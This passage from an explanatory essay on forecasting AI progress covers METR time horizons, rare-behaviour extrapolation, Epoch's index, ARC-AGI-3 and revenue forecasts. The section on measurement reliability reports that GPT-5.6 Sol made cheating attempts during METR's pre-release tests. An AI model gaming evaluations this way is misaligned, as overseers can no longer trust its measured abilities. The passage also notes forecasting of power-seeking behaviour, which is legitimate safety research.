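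OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as high-risk in both cybersecurity and biology. Such a rating partly reflects how cautious the company chooses to be, as did Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Forecasting it means predicting the company's judgement as well as the model's abilities, and even a correct forecast doesn't predict how many attacks people will carry out.

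### Predicting rare behaviour from a small test

A finished model can also surprise its developer, because users send it vastly more requests than evaluators do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict what would happen at that larger scale. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability $p$ that the model would do something harmful, and transformed it into a score:

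$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Among the worst prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold $\psi$ falls roughly linearly as $\psi$ rises. The researchers could therefore fit a line to the worst prompts in a small test and extrapolate to a much larger number of requests.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst prompt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the worst prompt's value by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the behaviour 0.2% of the time, and the worst of a million will produce it 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who ran each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

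Jones and colleagues reported that the method worked for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. This is a practical use of the mirage paper's point that probabilities can reveal a tendency that counting successes would miss. But the method predicts how one finished model will behave, not what the next model will be able to do. It also requires test prompts to resemble real ones, and people trying to get around the safeguards may send very different prompts.

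### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares AI with people using a measure that isn't capped at 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time human experts take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

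$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.8. The same curve gives it a 17% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so a short horizon doesn't rule out occasional success on much longer work.

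GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again doesn't always help. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon isn't the length of time a model can work by itself.

The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more long tasks, estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models released since 2023. The older task set gave 165 days for the recent period. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest reported horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. After another year of growth, the horizon would be about 17 hours at the 196-day rate and 33 hours at the 131-day rate, so fitting the trend only to models released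 since 2023 nearly doubles the forecast.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest reported horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By March she thought this forecast was far too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had been released, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once each. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

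METR published its latest update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the result is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is approximate because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the year wasn't over.

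Other forecasts were wrong in both directions. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. The November figures show no slowdown yet. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, overestimated progress that year. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that its curve implied an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The scenario also called for a SWE-Bench score of 85% by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75%.

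### How reliable the horizon is

Long time horizons are very hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions the difficulty of measurement in its full title.

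METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to more than 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR didn't consider any of the three robust.

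*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, though on an exponential trend that corresponds to only about four months. But the doubling time could still be wrong if METR had tended to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, which the available data couldn't rule out.

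The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the 2-to-30-minute range, a small improvement in a model could look like a sudden jump, much as in the mirage paper, even though the horizon is a continuous measure.

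### The Capabilities Index and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one kind of task. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In January 2026 Cotra put the recent rate at 15.5 points a year and predicted that the best score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year.

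GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the higher score. Cotra's forecast was at least 5 points too low, which is about four months of progress at the old rate. That is a modest error for a year-long forecast, and extending the earlier trend line predicted three-quarters of the increase.

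Her qualitative forecasts were also too conservative. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked ten of them in August and judged that AIs were reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. AIs had already beaten a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each of which she had given about an 80% chance of happening by December. But they were still nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

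It is harder to tell whether 174 was a large departure from the trend. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark data can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small increase in score might represent a large gain in ability or almost none. If so, the index can show that Fable 5.2 beat the forecast, but whether progress accelerated depends partly on the scale used.

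Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more steeply. This test puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment and that leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

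There is no good record of anyone predicting this. Cotra's forecasts didn't cover the test because she published them two months before it came out, and the earlier survey didn't cover it either. Her Pokémon prediction is the nearest equivalent, but it concerns one well-known game and doesn't give a date for success in unfamiliar ones. Extrapolating the index wouldn't have given a date either, unless forecasters knew which index value corresponded to success on this test.

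The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the steepness. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model finishes each level, compared with a human baseline, and squares the result:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, one that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs 1.2 times as many gets 69%. A model could therefore have been finishing levels in March and still have scored close to zero. Without squaring, those scores would be 10, 50 and 83%.

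The improvement is still real. A model that never finishes a level gets zero under either rule, and going from ten times the human number of actions to nearly matching it in eight months would be remarkable. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare how many levels the March and November models completed and how many actions they took. GPT-6.2 Astra's two results also differ by 30 points, so a forecast of "the ARC-AGI-3 score" would be ambiguous unless it specified the setup.

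### From test scores to useful work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

METR found something similar when it added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so a trend measured on those tasks may overstate progress elsewhere.

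Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. His estimates of the models' METR horizons at 80% reliability, based on index scores, were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The ratios are rough because the estimates are extrapolations and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But even a much smaller gap would matter to someone using the horizon to predict when AI could take over research.

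Forecasts of revenue, however, were too low. The survey respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, tripling revenue would have given only about $19 billion. Cotra also predicted little more than half the actual revenue, even though she had overestimated nearly every benchmark result for 2025.
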